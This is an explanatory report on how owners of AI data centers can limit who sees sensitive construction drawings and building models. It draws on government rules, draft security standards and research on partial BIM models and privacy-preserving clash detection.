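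GSA has since become much stricter about contractors' computers. On January 5, 2026, it issued a guide for contractor systems that store, process or transmit CUI. A contractor needs an outside assessment of its system and then GSA's approval, according to the legal site LexBlog. Ward & Berry's *GSA Quietly Raises the Cybersecurity Bar for Contractors Handling CUI* lists the measures that are compulsory from the start: multi-factor login, encryption of stored and transmitted CUI, prompt repair of critical flaws, and removal of systems that their makers no longer support. A contractor that lacks one of these cannot get approval by promising to add it later.

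It is less clear which contractors will have to comply, and when. In the law firm alert *GSA's New CUI Requirements*, Burkhart, McAdams and colleagues (2026) expect the guide to affect thousands of contractors. The guide has no formal phase-in period, and each contracting officer can decide whether to apply it to a new award, so two firms doing similar work on two federal buildings could face different requirements. JD Supra's *New GSA Guidance on Protecting CUI in Contractor Systems* describes a proposed rule from January 2025 that would put CUI requirements into contracts across the government. The rule was still pending when lawyers reviewed the guide in 2026.

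The guide may encourage agencies to divide their drawings, though that is not its purpose. A small painting firm, for example, might not be able to afford an outside assessment of its computers. If the agency can give the painters a set of drawings with no CUI, their computers need no approval and more firms can bid. The agency would have to prepare that set separately and check that nobody later sends the painters a marked drawing.

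### What binds a private AI data center

None of these rules applies to a data center simply because it is valuable. The SCIF rules cover facilities for government intelligence, and GSA's order covers property under the agency's control. A private AI company that built a SCIF on its site for an intelligence customer would have to follow the SCIF rules, but only for the SCIF and its plans. A government contract could also include CUI provisions. Without such a connection to the government, how the drawings are handled depends mainly on the owner's contracts.

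The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues has no rule on drawings or building models and does not require a construction security plan, although it borrows heavily from the SCIF specification for walls, shielding and alarms. It replaces the government parts of that specification with private ones. For example, secret AI models take the place of classified information, and the company's own vetting replaces security clearances.

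A few general clauses in the draft come close to restricting building drawings. The draft calls for alarms that follow Chapter 7 of the SCIF rules, and in the intelligence specification that chapter includes the restriction on alarm drawings. An owner could argue that the draft therefore adopts the restriction, but the restriction relies on a construction security plan, which the draft leaves out. The draft also repeats a NIST clause that contracts for a system should include requirements for protecting its security documents, and another that passes a main contractor's security duties down to subcontractors. An owner could stretch these to cover floor plans, although the draft's own guidance on the first clause is about AI chips and shielded racks.

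The omission is surprising because the draft is about measures that need years of planning, and control of drawings has to start before anyone shares the first one. The topic is probably missing because the draft is unfinished. It is version 0.1, covers only some of the controls its authors consider necessary, and is open to comments from AI companies and data-center operators.

Another draft from the same effort, the undated *SL5 Control Catalog*, lets users add security assumptions to a basic set of controls. One option is called "Distrust Construction Firms", which suggests it is meant for owners who think a builder could be working for an attacker. The next two options are "Placeholder 3" and "Placeholder 4", so the list was incomplete. Version 0.1 of the standard does not include "Distrust Construction Firms", and an owner cannot tell from the name alone which drawings to withhold.

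NIST's draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), has no rule on design documents either. It covers the computing environment, meaning the systems that run, store and manage AI work, and leaves the building, its power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. Private companies could in any case choose whether to follow it. Guo and Tomlinson also conclude that there are no established standards or guidelines specifically for AI data-center security, so the lack of a rule on drawings is part of a wider gap.

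A private owner can still copy much of the government's method by contract. The owner of the two-hall site could approve a construction security plan before sending anything to bidders, and name one person to decide who receives the alarm drawings. Its engineers could record weaknesses by ID number, while a few employees keep the list matching those numbers to rooms. These measures would cost little compared with the building.

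The owner would have more trouble copying the independent check. On a SCIF project, the site security manager writes the plan and a separate official approves it. Thiergart and colleagues would let a company's chief security officer or site security manager act as the accrediting authority, so one person could approve their own work. They list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. An owner could hire an outside reviewer, but could still overrule them.

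Neutral labels are also less useful in a data center, because the power and cooling show which rooms are computer halls. The labels could still hide details such as which of two similar halls will hold the model weights, but only if the halls look alike on every drawing a firm receives. If only one hall has heavy shielding in its walls, the contractor who installs the shielding will know which one is more sensitive.

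## Splitting the design among engineers and trades

Once the owner knows which parts of a design are sensitive, its engineers have to divide the design into packages that firms can build from. They can divide it by discipline, part of the building, level of detail or release date.

### Where to divide the design

Projects usually divide the design by discipline. An old design guide from NAVFAC, the US Navy's construction command, lists civil, landscape, architectural, structural, mechanical, plumbing, electrical and fire protection drawings, which mostly go to different trades. This keeps the camera layout away from the plumber. But each discipline's drawings cover the whole building, so the electrical firm still learns how every room gets its power.

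Dividing the work by zone limits that. On the two-hall site, one electrical firm could wire Hall A and another Hall B. NPSA allows for the same division in equipment lists. The owner can agree on COBie files that each cover one volume of the building.

Some buildings are easier to divide by zone than others. The U.S. Department of State (2025) planned a 4,500-square-meter annex in Kampala for all of the embassy's controlled-access functions, connected to the existing chancery, the main office building. A firm repairing the old chancery would need to know little more about the annex than where the two buildings join. Within a single building, Cofer and Rau (2022) write in *NAVFAC Washington CM Training* that pipes and cables serving other areas cannot pass through a SCIF unless the accrediting official agrees. A plumber working elsewhere on the floor therefore has less reason to see the SCIF's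 plan. A data-center owner could likewise route other services around the room that holds the model weights.

Site drawings can also be kept separate from building drawings. For designs that the Navy expected to repeat, NAVFAC told designers to put site plans, utility plans and foundations on different sheets from the building, so that the design would be easy to reuse. An owner who repeats a data-center design could do the same to let a distant equipment maker work from the building sheets without learning where the building will stand.

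Dividing the design by level of detail lets a firm see a system but not everything about it. A structural engineer, for example, needs a generator's weight and the position of its supports but not its control wiring. Another old NAVFAC manual, on security projects, advises keeping the final design documents unclassified if possible, although the record drawings may be classified. The Navy might then be able to hire a builder without a security clearance, though the builder would still see the finished work.

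Finally, the owner can withhold information until a firm needs it. If the owner releases the final route of a fiber cable a week before installation, the losing bidders never receive it and a copy has less time to leak. However, the installer still learns just as much, and if the route turns out to be blocked, there is little time to find another.

### What each installer needs to know

Installers need instructions, but often not the reasons for them. *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)* (Lynch and Heup, 2024), training material for Navy engineers, uses the example of the classified list of threat ratings for different countries. Designers and contractors need to know what protection to build because of a country's rating, but may not need to know the rating itself.

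An electrician needs to know where each circuit starts and ends, the size and route of the cable, the breaker settings and the grounding. The electrician usually doesn't need to know what the equipment does, but an ordinary panel schedule, the table of circuits that one distribution panel feeds, lists every load by name. It might include "camera recorder", "chilled-water pump 3" and "door controllers, east wing", which would show which breaker turns off the cameras. The owner can replace each name with a code, a voltage and a load in kilowatts.

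Safety limits how finely the design can be split. Before working on a panel, electricians must know every source that could make it live, including generators and batteries. Electricians working where the main and backup supplies meet therefore have to see both, even though a saboteur would want to find that point. The owner can still give each crew only the part of the one-line diagram around its own panels and keep the whole diagram for the engineer who controls the switching.

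The cooling design is already split across several kinds of sheet. University of Maryland, Baltimore's *UMB Standard Drawing Numbers and Sheet Titles* (2026) has separate sheets for the piping on each floor, the mechanical rooms, the cooling schematic, the controls and the equipment schedules. A crew hanging pipes on the second floor needs that floor's piping plan, with pipe sizes, supports and valves. The crew can work without the schematic, but the firm that balances and tests the system needs it. The owner should also check the schedules and control drawings for references to other systems, such as the panel that feeds each pump or its controller's network connection.

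It is harder to hide how much computing the cooling serves. Water flowing at one liter per second carries away about 4.2 kilowatts of heat for each degree Celsius it warms. If a pipe carries 120 liters per second and the water returns 10 degrees warmer, it removes about five megawatts (120 × 10 × 4.2 = 5,040 kilowatts). Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so a cooling engineer can estimate a hall's power use even if the owner has deleted that figure from every sheet.

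A network installer needs to know each cable's two ends, type, path and label. The installer can run a fiber from one coded rack to another without knowing which telephone company will use it or whether it is the main connection or the backup. Carriers' names at the entry point reveal the company, and a note such as "diverse route, see site plan" points to the other cable. If the owner gives the two routes to different crews, neither crew can tell from its own drawings that both cables pass through the same chamber near the gate. Neither can then report the problem, so the owner's own engineer has to check that the routes are separate.

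Security installers have to know where each device goes and how its cables run, which is most of what makes a security drawing sensitive. The owner can still withhold the risk assessment, the guards' response times and the devices in areas where another crew works. It can remove more of the security details from other firms' drawings. One sheet in the D.C. Department of General Services' *Standard Security Details* (2010) shows a door with a card reader and an electric lock, and a note that the conduit runs to the "access system central equipment location". The sheet is generic, but if a project's door drawings repeated the note with a room number, the carpenter who hangs the door would learn where the door controls are. The carpenter's drawing could instead show the conduit ending at a box above the ceiling.

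### Thinner packages

Only a few of the owner's staff should hold the key that links neutral room codes, such as "Room 114" on the two-hall site, to the real names. The Department of Defense uses the same separation for SCIF weaknesses recorded by ID number. The codes should not follow a pattern, because "CAM-01" to "CAM-48" would reveal the type and number of devices.

The owner also has to decide whether every package should use the same codes. If the power and cooling drawings both refer to Room 114, two firms that compare files can combine what they know about it. Different codes would make this harder, but then the electrician and the pipefitter could not easily discuss a leak in a room that one calls 114 and the other 362, and such confusion could be deadly during a fire. A reasonable compromise is to use the room numbers on the doors in every package and different equipment codes in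 each. The key to the codes needs stronger protection than any single package, because anyone who steals it can decode them all.

A partial plan shows only the area where a firm works. A printed copy omits the rest of the floor, but a CAD or BIM file may still contain it outside the visible frame. The National Park Service gives a contractor the original CAD or BIM files only after the contractor signs the agency's transfer terms. A data-center owner could add a technical safeguard by exporting a new file that contains only the objects in the firm's package. The sheet index also needs editing, because a full list of titles shows which systems the building has, even to a firm that receives only ten sheets.

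Security drawings can form a separate package. A NAVFAC manual describes two kinds of security design: a stand-alone design with the details needed to buy and install the system, and one that is part of the total design and must be coordinated with other designers' work. A separate package has fewer readers, but the system still depends on doors and circuits in other firms' drawings. *Holistic Data Center Security Design*, by Searles and Hoppel, recommends having a security consultant on the design team from the beginning, because security measures added later are expensive and may work poorly. An owner can involve the consultant early and still limit who sees the security drawings if the consultant tells the architect and engineers what to provide and keeps the device layout in the security package.

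A performance specification states the required result and leaves the design to the installer. NAVFAC used one for sprinklers, so its project drawings normally showed neither the sprinklers nor their branch pipes. An owner could ask for cameras that can identify a face at every door of Hall A, without drawing where the cameras go. Under the American Institute of Architects (AIA) contract form *B112 Exhibit A* (2022), the architect sets out performance criteria and the contractor is expected to add shop drawings and product data.

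A performance specification protects the layout from losing bidders more than from the firm that wins the job. Nobody has drawn the layout during bidding, so no bidder can see it. The winner then designs it, and so knows it better than a firm that only installed someone else's design would.

Losing bidders are still a concern because there are so many of them. If five general contractors bid for the two-hall site, and each asks three firms in each of four trades for a price, as many as 65 firms receive drawings and only five get work. The owner can give bidders a bid set with quantities, ratings and approximate cable lengths, and keep the exact routes and the full one-line diagram for the construction set.

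Lynch and Heup describe a Navy review that screens documents before public release, including requests for design-build proposals. Reviewers remove or change sensitive details, such as an antenna's purpose and frequency range. Public owners who remove details from drawings may have to remove them for every bidder. The University of California's *UC Facilities Manual*, for instance, requires identical bidding documents for all bidders in its informal competitions. A private owner has more freedom to show additional details to a short list of bidders. A bidder who cannot see a cable's route is likely to raise its price to cover the uncertainty, and may ask for more money if the route turns out to be longer than expected.

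### Nondisclosure and the return of files

Nondisclosure terms protect information that the owner has to share. According to Professional Security, the 2015 British specification calls for these terms as early as the tender. They should also cover the bidders' own contractors and require unsuccessful bidders to return or destroy the data.

Britain's Ministry of Justice includes its *Security Aspects Letter* in contracts for work on prisons, courts and other buildings. The ministry decides which procurement packages count as sensitive. A firm signs a nondisclosure agreement before reading any tender documents and must have similar agreements with its own suppliers. The ministry checks these supplier agreements in quarterly audits. Only a named need-to-know group may open the project files, and the contractor's security manager keeps a register of where each document is.

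The letter defines "documents" to include models, photographs and bills of quantities as well as drawings. They all remain the ministry's property, and the contractor must return them or certify that it has destroyed them securely. It must also recover the documents held by its subcontractors. When someone leaves the project early, the contractor submits a data destruction form at that point rather than when the building is finished. The letter also covers aggregation, where a large store of ordinary project files may need the same protection as sensitive ones.

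An audit can confirm that a subcontractor signed an agreement, but a destruction certificate is only the firm's own statement that it destroyed the drawings. Some firms also have good reasons to keep drawings, such as a dispute over payment or a defect that appears years later. The ministry allows for this by having the contractor protect the documents until final payment, then agree with the ministry which ones to return, destroy or keep.

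GSA has had similar aims since March 2002, when it told staff to give building information only to those with a need to know, record who received it, and make sure it was safeguarded and properly destroyed. GSA OIG nevertheless reported two breaches involving sensitive building drawings since May 2007. An older GSA drawing standard also called for a notice on each document with instructions to destroy it properly when no longer needed. Such a notice is easy to add and can reach a subcontractor's employee who has never seen the contract.

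### Design-bid-build and design-build

The type of contract affects when the owner can divide the design. In design-bid-build, the owner's designers finish the construction documents before the owner hires a builder. The Department of Defense's *UFC 4-171-05* (2005), a guide to Army Reserve buildings, describes contractors competing on price using a comprehensive and detailed set of documents. In design-build, one firm contracts to do both design and construction. Design-build often starts from a performance specification, as in the Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-1036A*, a handbook on military housing.

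The US Navy requires design-bid-build when an entire facility is a SCIF. According to Lynch and Heup, design-bid-build should also be the first option when a SCIF takes up a major part of the facility or the project is outside the United States and its territories. In October 2024, the Navy was revising the instruction that contains this rule.

The rule's main advantage is that it lets the Navy settle the security requirements before they go into the construction contract. The security manager can refine the construction security plan and the measures against stray signals while the design develops. Cofer and Rau explain that in design-build, the requirements have to go into the request for proposals before a final design exists. A design-build firm may also have been drawing the building for months before the plan is approved. The Navy will not award a design-bid-build construction contract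 without an approved plan, but on a design-build project only the construction on site has to wait for approval, and the builder may clear the land and demolish old structures in the meantime.

These reasons concern the quality of the security requirements and have little to do with how many people see the drawings, a point on which the two methods are more evenly matched. Every bidder in a design-bid-build competition can receive the complete design unless the owner removes material from the bid set, while design-build bidders may get only a brief and a performance specification. The winning design-builder, however, holds the whole design because it produced it. Design-bid-build does give the owner a period when the design is complete and no builder has it, which is the best time to divide it into packages.

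Design-build is usually faster. Adamo Security's *Four reasons to select the design-build project delivery method* estimates that a million-dollar SCIF project might take nine months with design-bid-build and five with design-build. Adamo sells design-build, so its figures are marketing, but a time saving is plausible. Burbury and colleagues also say that design-build is faster, because some construction can begin before the design is final. The method can also be used for some secure work. Mortenson's *Missile Support Facility Addition*, a page from an American builder, describes a design-build project with one area built to SCIF level.

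The Kampala annex uses a compromise called bridging, in which an architect working for the owner prepares part of the design and a design-builder completes it. A data-center owner could set the zones, the room codes and the contents of each package during the bridging stage, before the design-builder joins the project.

Most large data centers have used design-build, and Burbury and colleagues report growing interest in EPC (engineering, procurement and construction) contracts, which give the contractor even more of the work and the owner less influence over the design. They also describe two arrangements that would help an owner divide information. On the largest AI projects, the owner may put the most critical parts and the civil works in separate contract packages with different pricing. Some owners also order critical computer equipment themselves and hand it to the builder to install.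 They do this for price and speed, but it also lets them withhold the make and quantity of the computers from the builder until delivery.

That account rests on the experience of lawyers at one firm. The other published advice also comes from companies and their trade bodies, and is more general. The Security Industry Association's *Data Center Security Principles* recommends giving people only the minimum access they need, but does not apply this to drawings. Neither Searles and Hoppel nor Burbury and colleagues describe an owner dividing its drawings to keep them secret. The detailed rules in this area were written for prisons and government buildings, and a data-center owner has to adapt them.

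The Security Industry Association also recommends having fewer vendors, mainly because simpler systems are easier to maintain and update. Dividing a design tends to add vendors. With two electrical firms on the two-hall site, each firm knows half as much, but thieves have two offices to target. The division is worthwhile if half the power system is much less useful to an attacker than the whole. It is not worthwhile if the two halls are identical, because the drawings of Hall A also describe Hall B.

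### An access matrix for the two-hall site

An access matrix puts these decisions in one table. The example below covers six types of information and nine recipients. To keep the table short, each of the four systems has its own firm, which both designs and installs it. The general contractor hires the electrical and cooling firms, and the owner hires the network and security firms.

"Full" means all the information of that type, and "part" means only what the recipient's work requires. A firm marked "none" may still see plain shapes that reserve space for other firms' equipment. Before the split, all eight firms use the same shared folder, but the code officials receive only the drawings they need to approve the building.

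| Recipient | Site and structure | Power | Cooling | Network | Security | Tenant and equipment identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before splitting** | | | | | | |
| Each of the eight firms | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Code officials | Full | Full | Full | None | Part | Part |
| **After splitting** | | | | | | |
| Architect | Full | Part | Part | Part | Part | None |
| Structural engineer | Full | Part | Part | None | None | None |
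| Electrical firm | Part | Full | Part | Part | Part | Part |
| Cooling firm | Part | Part | Full | None | Part | Part |
| Network firm | Part | Part | None | Full | None | Part |
| Security firm | Full | Part | None | Part | Full | Part |
| General contractor | Full | Full | Full | Part | Part | Part |
| Commissioning firm | Part | Full | Full | Part | Part | Part |
| Code officials | Full | Full | Full | None | Part | Part |

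Each "part" needs a written definition, or people will interpret it broadly. The electrical firm's part of the security information might be only the load and circuit type of the unnamed cabinet in Room 114. The cooling firm's part might be the position of the security grilles in the ducts.

The split reduces the number of "full" entries from 51 to 15, but the benefit is uneven. Full security information and full network information each go to one recipient instead of eight. Nobody outside the owner's staff has the complete list of tenants and equipment. But power and cooling would interest a saboteur most, and four recipients still have full information on each, down from nine.

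The general contractor keeps full power and cooling information because it has to answer for the work of the firms it hires. The owner could also hire those firms directly, but would then have to coordinate them and pay when one delayed another. The commissioning firm needs to know how the power and cooling systems work to test how they respond to a failure. Both, like the electrical firm, also hold at least part of every other type of information, so counting only "full" entries understates what they could piece together.

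The owner has to update the matrix whenever a firm joins, leaves or takes on more work, and make sure the file permissions match it. GSA's rules limit sensitive building information to recipients with a legitimate business need, but the GSA Office of Inspector General found that users without such a need, including contractors, could open documents with sensitive information in the agency's Google Drive.

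## Fitting the separate models together without showing everything

After an owner splits a design into packages, somebody still has to make sure the parts fit together. The space above a data-center corridor may hold chilled-water pipes, air ducts, cable trays and steel beams, all drawn by different firms. Each model can be correct on its own, but two of them may put different objects in the same place. *AEC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems on construction tasks, describes poor coordination between architects, engineers and builders as often the main cause of delays and budget overruns.

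*AEC-Bench* also notes that teams still do most of this coordination on two-dimensional drawings. A pipe and a tray that cross look the same on a floor plan whether they touch or pass a meter apart, so an engineer has to find both heights and compare them. Clash detection software does this for every object in the building, but it normally needs all the models together, which need-to-know control is meant to avoid.

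### How clash detection works

The firms first agree on shared coordinates, meaning one origin, one set of units and one direction for north. If the electrical firm measures heights from the concrete slab and the mechanical firm measures them from a raised floor 600 mm above it, every pipe in the combined model will be 600 mm too low. buildingSMART International, which maintains the main open format for building models, advises teams to check the quality of each model before combining them into a federated model and running the clash rules.

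If two models have 10,000 objects each, there are 100 million possible pairs between them, too many to compare in detail. The software therefore encloses each object in a simple box, called a bounding box, and discards any pair whose boxes do not overlap, because those objects cannot touch. Spatial's *clash detection*, a page from a geometry software maker, explains that the detailed analysis then covers only the remaining pairs. Objects in those pairs may still not touch. For example, a pipe running diagonally across a room has a large, mostly empty box that overlaps many others, but the pipe may touch nothing.

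The detailed step can also make mistakes. Autodesk's Navisworks, a widely used checking program, represents every surface as triangles. Its normal test looks for triangles that cross and can miss clashes in which none do, according to an older Autodesk manual. *A Building as a Repository* (2026) describes an experimental system whose geometry software reported success but returned an overlap of zero for some shapes twisted by nine degrees or more. The system now gives no answer in such cases.

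Autodesk distinguishes hard clashes, where two objects intersect, from clearance clashes, where they come closer than a set distance. The user also sets a tolerance so that the software leaves out overlaps small enough for workers to fix on site. The software then lists the remaining pairs of clashing objects. In Autodesk's *Clash Detective Workflow*, the team assigns each problem to a responsible party and circulates a report.

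Many entries on the list are not real problems. *Engineering as Code* (2026) gives the example of a pipe that is supposed to pass through a wall, which the software reports because nobody modeled the opening. Designers see so many false clashes that they learn to ignore them and may overlook a real one. Chahrour, Hafeez and colleagues, in *Cost-benefit analysis of BIM-enabled design clash detection & resolution*, put the share of false positives at 50 percent. Ailem and Boton (2026), in *Automating clash relevance filtering in BIM-based multidisciplinary coordination using machine learning*, try to separate true clashes from false ones automatically.

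### A pipe and a cable tray

Suppose two firms on the two-hall site have drawn the corridor outside Hall A. Heights are in millimeters above the finished floor. The electrical firm's cable tray, 600 mm wide and 100 mm deep, runs east to west and occupies heights from 3,000 to 3,100. The mechanical firm's pipe crosses it from north to south. The pipe is 220 mm in diameter with its center at 3,180, so it occupies heights from 3,070 to 3,290.

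The bounding boxes overlap in all three directions, and the detailed test shows that the pipe reaches 30 mm into the tray. The software reports a hard clash when the tolerance is 10 mm. A 50 mm tolerance would cause it to omit the clash, and the pipefitter would discover the problem during installation.

The mechanical firm raises the pipe by 40 mm. The pipe now clears the tray by 10 mm and passes the hard test. But it carries chilled water and needs 50 mm of insulation, so a clearance test set at 50 mm reports the same pair again. The firm raises the pipe by another 60 mm. The insulation now fits above the tray, but its top is at 3,440 mm, and the underside of a steel beam crossing the same spot is at 3,400 mm.

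The insulated pipe does not fit between the tray and the beam, because it needs 320 mm and the gap is 300 mm. The electrical firm has to lower its tray by at least 20 mm, or the pipe has to take another route. The engineers needed only the positions and sizes of these three objects to find the conflict.

### Hiding what an object is

A placeholder volume is a plain solid that reserves space for equipment without identifying it. The electrical firm could replace its tray with an unlabeled box of the same size, and every test in the example would give the same result.

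A larger box can hide more. Six insulated pipes, each 320 mm across and 100 mm from the next, fit in a single box about 2.4 meters wide, and someone who sees only the box cannot count or measure them. But the software will also report a clash for a thin conduit that would fit between the pipes, so the firm that draws the conduit will have to ask the owner or route it around the box.

A placeholder box still shows that something is there and roughly how big it is. Six equal boxes in a yard beside a data center are probably generators. The model also has to show the space needed for doors to open and the points where pipes and cables connect, and these details narrow down what the equipment could be. If a box changes size between two versions of the model, the owner has probably chosen a product. Rounding every box up to the next half meter would hide some of this but leave space that nobody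 can use.

Placeholders can also cause the clashes they are meant to prevent. Chahrour and colleagues list them among the causes because designers insert them and leave the real component for later. An engineer on the owner's side therefore has to compare the actual equipment with its placeholder whenever either changes.

Another option is to keep the exact shape of each object and delete the data attached to it, such as the maker, rating and name. This suits pipes and ducts, whose shapes are ordinary, but a camera or generator is easy to recognize by shape alone. The connections between pipes also show which equipment depends on which, even without labels.

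Deleting too much information makes the clash check worse. Bentley's *iTwin Clash Detection API* gives an example rule that ignores all clashes between wooden doors and concrete walls. The rule works only if the software can identify which objects are doors and what they are made of. buildingSMART International also wants every object to carry the minimum information needed to identify and categorize it. An owner could keep a broad category for each object, such as "pipe" or "equipment", and delete the rest.

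### Sending only part of the model

A firm working in one corridor may not need the rest of the building in any form. *A Multi-Server Information-Sharing Environment for Cross-Party Collaboration on A Private Cloud* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to send each firm only a partial model. Zhang and colleagues first published this work in the journal *Automation in Construction* in 2017.

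Each firm keeps its own model on its own server. A central program, the global controller, keeps an index of each shared object's location, owner and permissions. Every object has one owner at a time, and only that owner may change it. A firm can keep an object private or share read-only copies with other firms.

To get a partial model, a firm needs a model view definition, a machine-readable description of the information it requires. The project leader or the other firms approve this definition. The software then tests the objects on the servers against the rules in the definition and copies the ones that match.

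The links between objects need separate treatment. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a request for columns and the construction task "Zone B". Taken literally, the request returns every column in the model, but their method returns only the columns linked to that task. This discloses less and keeps the links intact.

When the firm sends its changes back, the software has to distinguish objects the firm deleted from objects the firm never received. It therefore removes an object from the main model only if the returned file marks it as deleted. It adds new objects, updates existing ones, and applies seven rules to repair the links. If the firm deletes one pump from a group, for example, the software takes that pump off the group's list and keeps the others. The method depends on the firm's own software adding the deletion mark. Without that mark, a deleted pipe stays in the main model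 and continues to clash with other objects.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system in a laboratory with data from the new airport terminal in Kunming, China. Chinese public research funds paid for the work, together with a joint center of Tsinghua University and the construction software company Glodon. The table shows what each of the six parties ended up with.

| Party | Data on its server (gigabytes) | Data objects received from others |
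|---|---|---|
| Owner | 98.3 | 2,684,609 |
| Operation and maintenance firm | 131.5 | 2,684,609 |
| Mechanical and electrical contractor | 82.1 | 2,283,040 |
| BIM consultant | 53.4 | 0 |
| Low-voltage systems contractor | 8.5 | 42,277 |
| Baggage systems contractor | 3.5 | 27,288 |

The method worked well for small trades such as the baggage contractor, which received about 1 percent as many objects as the owner. But the mechanical and electrical contractor received 85 percent as many, and the BIM consultant received none only because it had produced all the design models itself. A spy at any of the top four parties in the table would have had models of a large part of the terminal.

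Separate servers have their own weaknesses. The system automatically copies shared objects to every firm that needs them, so there are more computers to break into. The controller's index shows who holds what, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the controller can threaten privacy and suggest putting it on the owner's server. A partial model would also be hard to inspect by eye before sending. In one test, an extract of the drainage on parts of two basement floors had 6,878 physical components but more than two million data objects.

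Identifiers can leak information too. In the open format that Zhang and colleagues used, each main object keeps the same identifier throughout the data exchange. As with equipment codes on drawings, the owner could give each firm different identifiers so that their files are harder to match, but the owner's software would have to translate them back whenever a firm returned its changes.

Some links lead to objects that the recipient is not allowed to see. Zhang and colleagues leave these links out of the extract. The system in *A Building as a Repository* keeps a link when an object it depends on is absent, and marks the link "unresolved". An engineer who sees the mark is less likely to assume that a withheld valve does not exist. But the mark also reveals that something is missing and what it connects to.

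### Filtering by role and task

The owner can also choose the partial model according to who is asking and why. Hilbert, Scherer and Araujo proposed an early version of this in *Multi-model-based Access Control in Construction Projects* (2012). Ordinary role-based control bases a person's permissions on their role. Theirs also considers which object the person wants and the current situation, including the project phase.

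The filter uses templates that set a level of detail for each kind of information, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. When the owner asks for bids, a bidder gets the building model at 0.5, the least detailed version of the schedule, and no cost data. During contract negotiations, the building model stays at 0.5 while the cost data rises to 0.7. After the award, both rise to 1.

When someone requests a model, the system determines the person's current role, checks the permissions for the task and looks for a matching template. If no model exists yet at the right level of detail, the system makes one from a more detailed model. If there is no template for the task, the system either refuses the request or sends the whole model, depending on a setting. An owner who cares about secrecy should choose refusal, even though people will sometimes have to wait for a drawing.

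Hilbert and colleagues called their approach "only roughly sketched", and most of the templates were still under development. The approach also does not prevent aggregation, because the filter checks each request separately. For example, a design-build contractor might legitimately ask for the power model as a designer in March and the cooling model as an installer in September.

### Letting the owner run the check

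No trade needs to see the combined model if the owner runs the clash check and tells each firm only about its own clashes. *Secure Two-party Protocols for Point Inclusion Problem* (2007), a cryptography paper, points out that private geometry problems are trivial when a trusted party may see everyone's data. On a data center, the owner is the natural choice because it is already entitled to the whole design.

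Some of the software for this already exists. Autodesk's *Overview of Clash Detective Tool* describes a search through the "total project model", so whoever operates the tool can see everything. The owner could limit that role to one employee, working on a computer with no outside connection. Tech Soft 3D's *Clash Manager*, a trial version of a clash tool for web applications, does the calculation on a server and sends only the results to the user. The company chose this arrangement because very large models are slow to process, but an owner could also use it to keep the models secret.

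Chahrour and colleagues describe a project that worked somewhat like this. Two contractors were building a rail tunnel and, next to it, a street with underground parking. Each contractor checked its own work, and both gave their models to the owner's BIM consultant, who found 74 clashes where the projects met. The purpose was coordination, not secrecy, and the parties discussed the clashes in meetings using three-dimensional views.

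A picture of one clash can undo much of the protection, because it usually shows the surrounding objects too. The owner could instead write that the pipe in Hall A's corridor enters a reserved space by 30 mm at a certain grid line. The mechanical firm can act on that, although it still learns that something is there.

### What repeated clash checks reveal

A firm that can run unlimited checks can work out the hidden model from the results. Suppose the mechanical firm knows only that the underside of a hidden tray is between 2,500 and 3,500 mm above the floor. It submits a test block that fills the space from 2,500 to 3,000 mm. If the block clashes, the underside is below 3,000 mm, and if it doesn't, the underside is at 3,000 mm or higher, so either result halves the range.

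Ten such tests reduce a range of 1,000 mm to about 1 mm, because halving ten times divides by 1,024 (the tolerance adds a small error). A box has six faces, so about 60 tests would give its position and size. The firm could avoid making 60 submissions by filling the corridor with thousands of small cubes, submitting them as one model, and seeing which ones clash. A corridor ceiling space 20 meters long, 4 meters wide and 1 meter high holds 80,000 cubes of 100 mm.

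A limit on the number of checks is therefore not enough. The owner should also reject objects that do not belong in the firm's package and look into design changes that seem to have no engineering purpose. It could run the check once a week for everyone and report only the clashes that need action. But honest engineers also move pipes up and down to find a gap, as the mechanical firm did in the example, so a spy who does this slowly would be hard to tell from them.

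Encryption can remove the need for a trusted party, but it does not solve this problem. In secure two-party computation, two firms calculate a joint answer without showing each other their data. *A Secure Two-Party Computation Protocol for Intersection Detection between Two Convex Hulls* (Chapnevis and Sadeghiyan, 2020) applies this to convex shapes, which are solids without dents or holes.

They use the Minkowski difference, the set of all results from subtracting a point in one shape from a point in the other. The shapes intersect exactly when this set contains zero, because only subtracting a point from itself gives zero. In height, for example, the pipe originally occupied 3,070 to 3,290 mm and the tray 3,000 to 3,100 mm, so the differences run from −30 to 290 mm and include zero. After the first move of 40 mm, they run from 10 to 330 mm, so the pipe no longer touches the tray.

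In three dimensions, the method searches for a direction in which a flat plane separates the shapes. The firms use a form of encryption that lets them add numbers without decrypting them. At each step, they learn the direction from a point on one shape to a point on the other but not the distance between them, so neither can pinpoint the other's object.

Chapnevis and Sadeghiyan tested this on simple convex shapes such as pyramids and cuboids. A bent pipe is not convex, so a firm would have to divide it into pieces and test each one. The method also assumes that both firms follow the procedure, even if they are curious about the data they receive. A firm working for an intelligence service might not follow it. Novedge's *MPC for Collaborative Design* (2025), a software seller's blog post, proposes encrypted design checks that reveal only whether there is a clash, but it gives little reason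 to think that such checks are practical for a whole building.

Even perfect encryption would not prevent the ten-step search. Secure computation guarantees only that participants learn nothing beyond what they can work out from their own data and the answer. In a clash check, a participant can work out the hidden object's position from the answers, one test at a time.

People on site can also measure things they were never sent drawings or models of. *Agent2BIM* (2026) tested AI agents that build models of pipes and ducts from recordings of finished work. When the images carried no scale, the agents correctly found only 12 of 107 components in one setup and 46 in another, and recovered less than 15 percent of the connections. One setup had almost no geometric error, but the researchers had used its output to refine their reference model, so that result is weak evidence of accuracy. For now,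 an intruder with a few unscaled images would get a poor model, but a worker who can scan the room is a more serious concern.

### What coordination errors cost

Withholding information isn't worthwhile if it causes expensive mistakes. Chahrour and colleagues estimated what the 74 clashes between the tunnel and the street would have cost if nobody had found them before construction. In the worst example, a storm-water pipe 1.2 meters wide ran into a concrete structure. Fixing this early cost $9,822. The team estimated that finding it after the concrete was in place would have cost $1,632,737, because the contractor would have had to demolish the structure and rebuild it elsewhere.

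The team sorted the clashes by severity and multiplied the number in each group by an average cost.

| Severity | Clashes | Assumed cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3 | $1,025,000 | $3.075 million |
| Medium | 25 | $350,000 | $8.75 million |
| Minor | 46 | $75,000 | $3.45 million |

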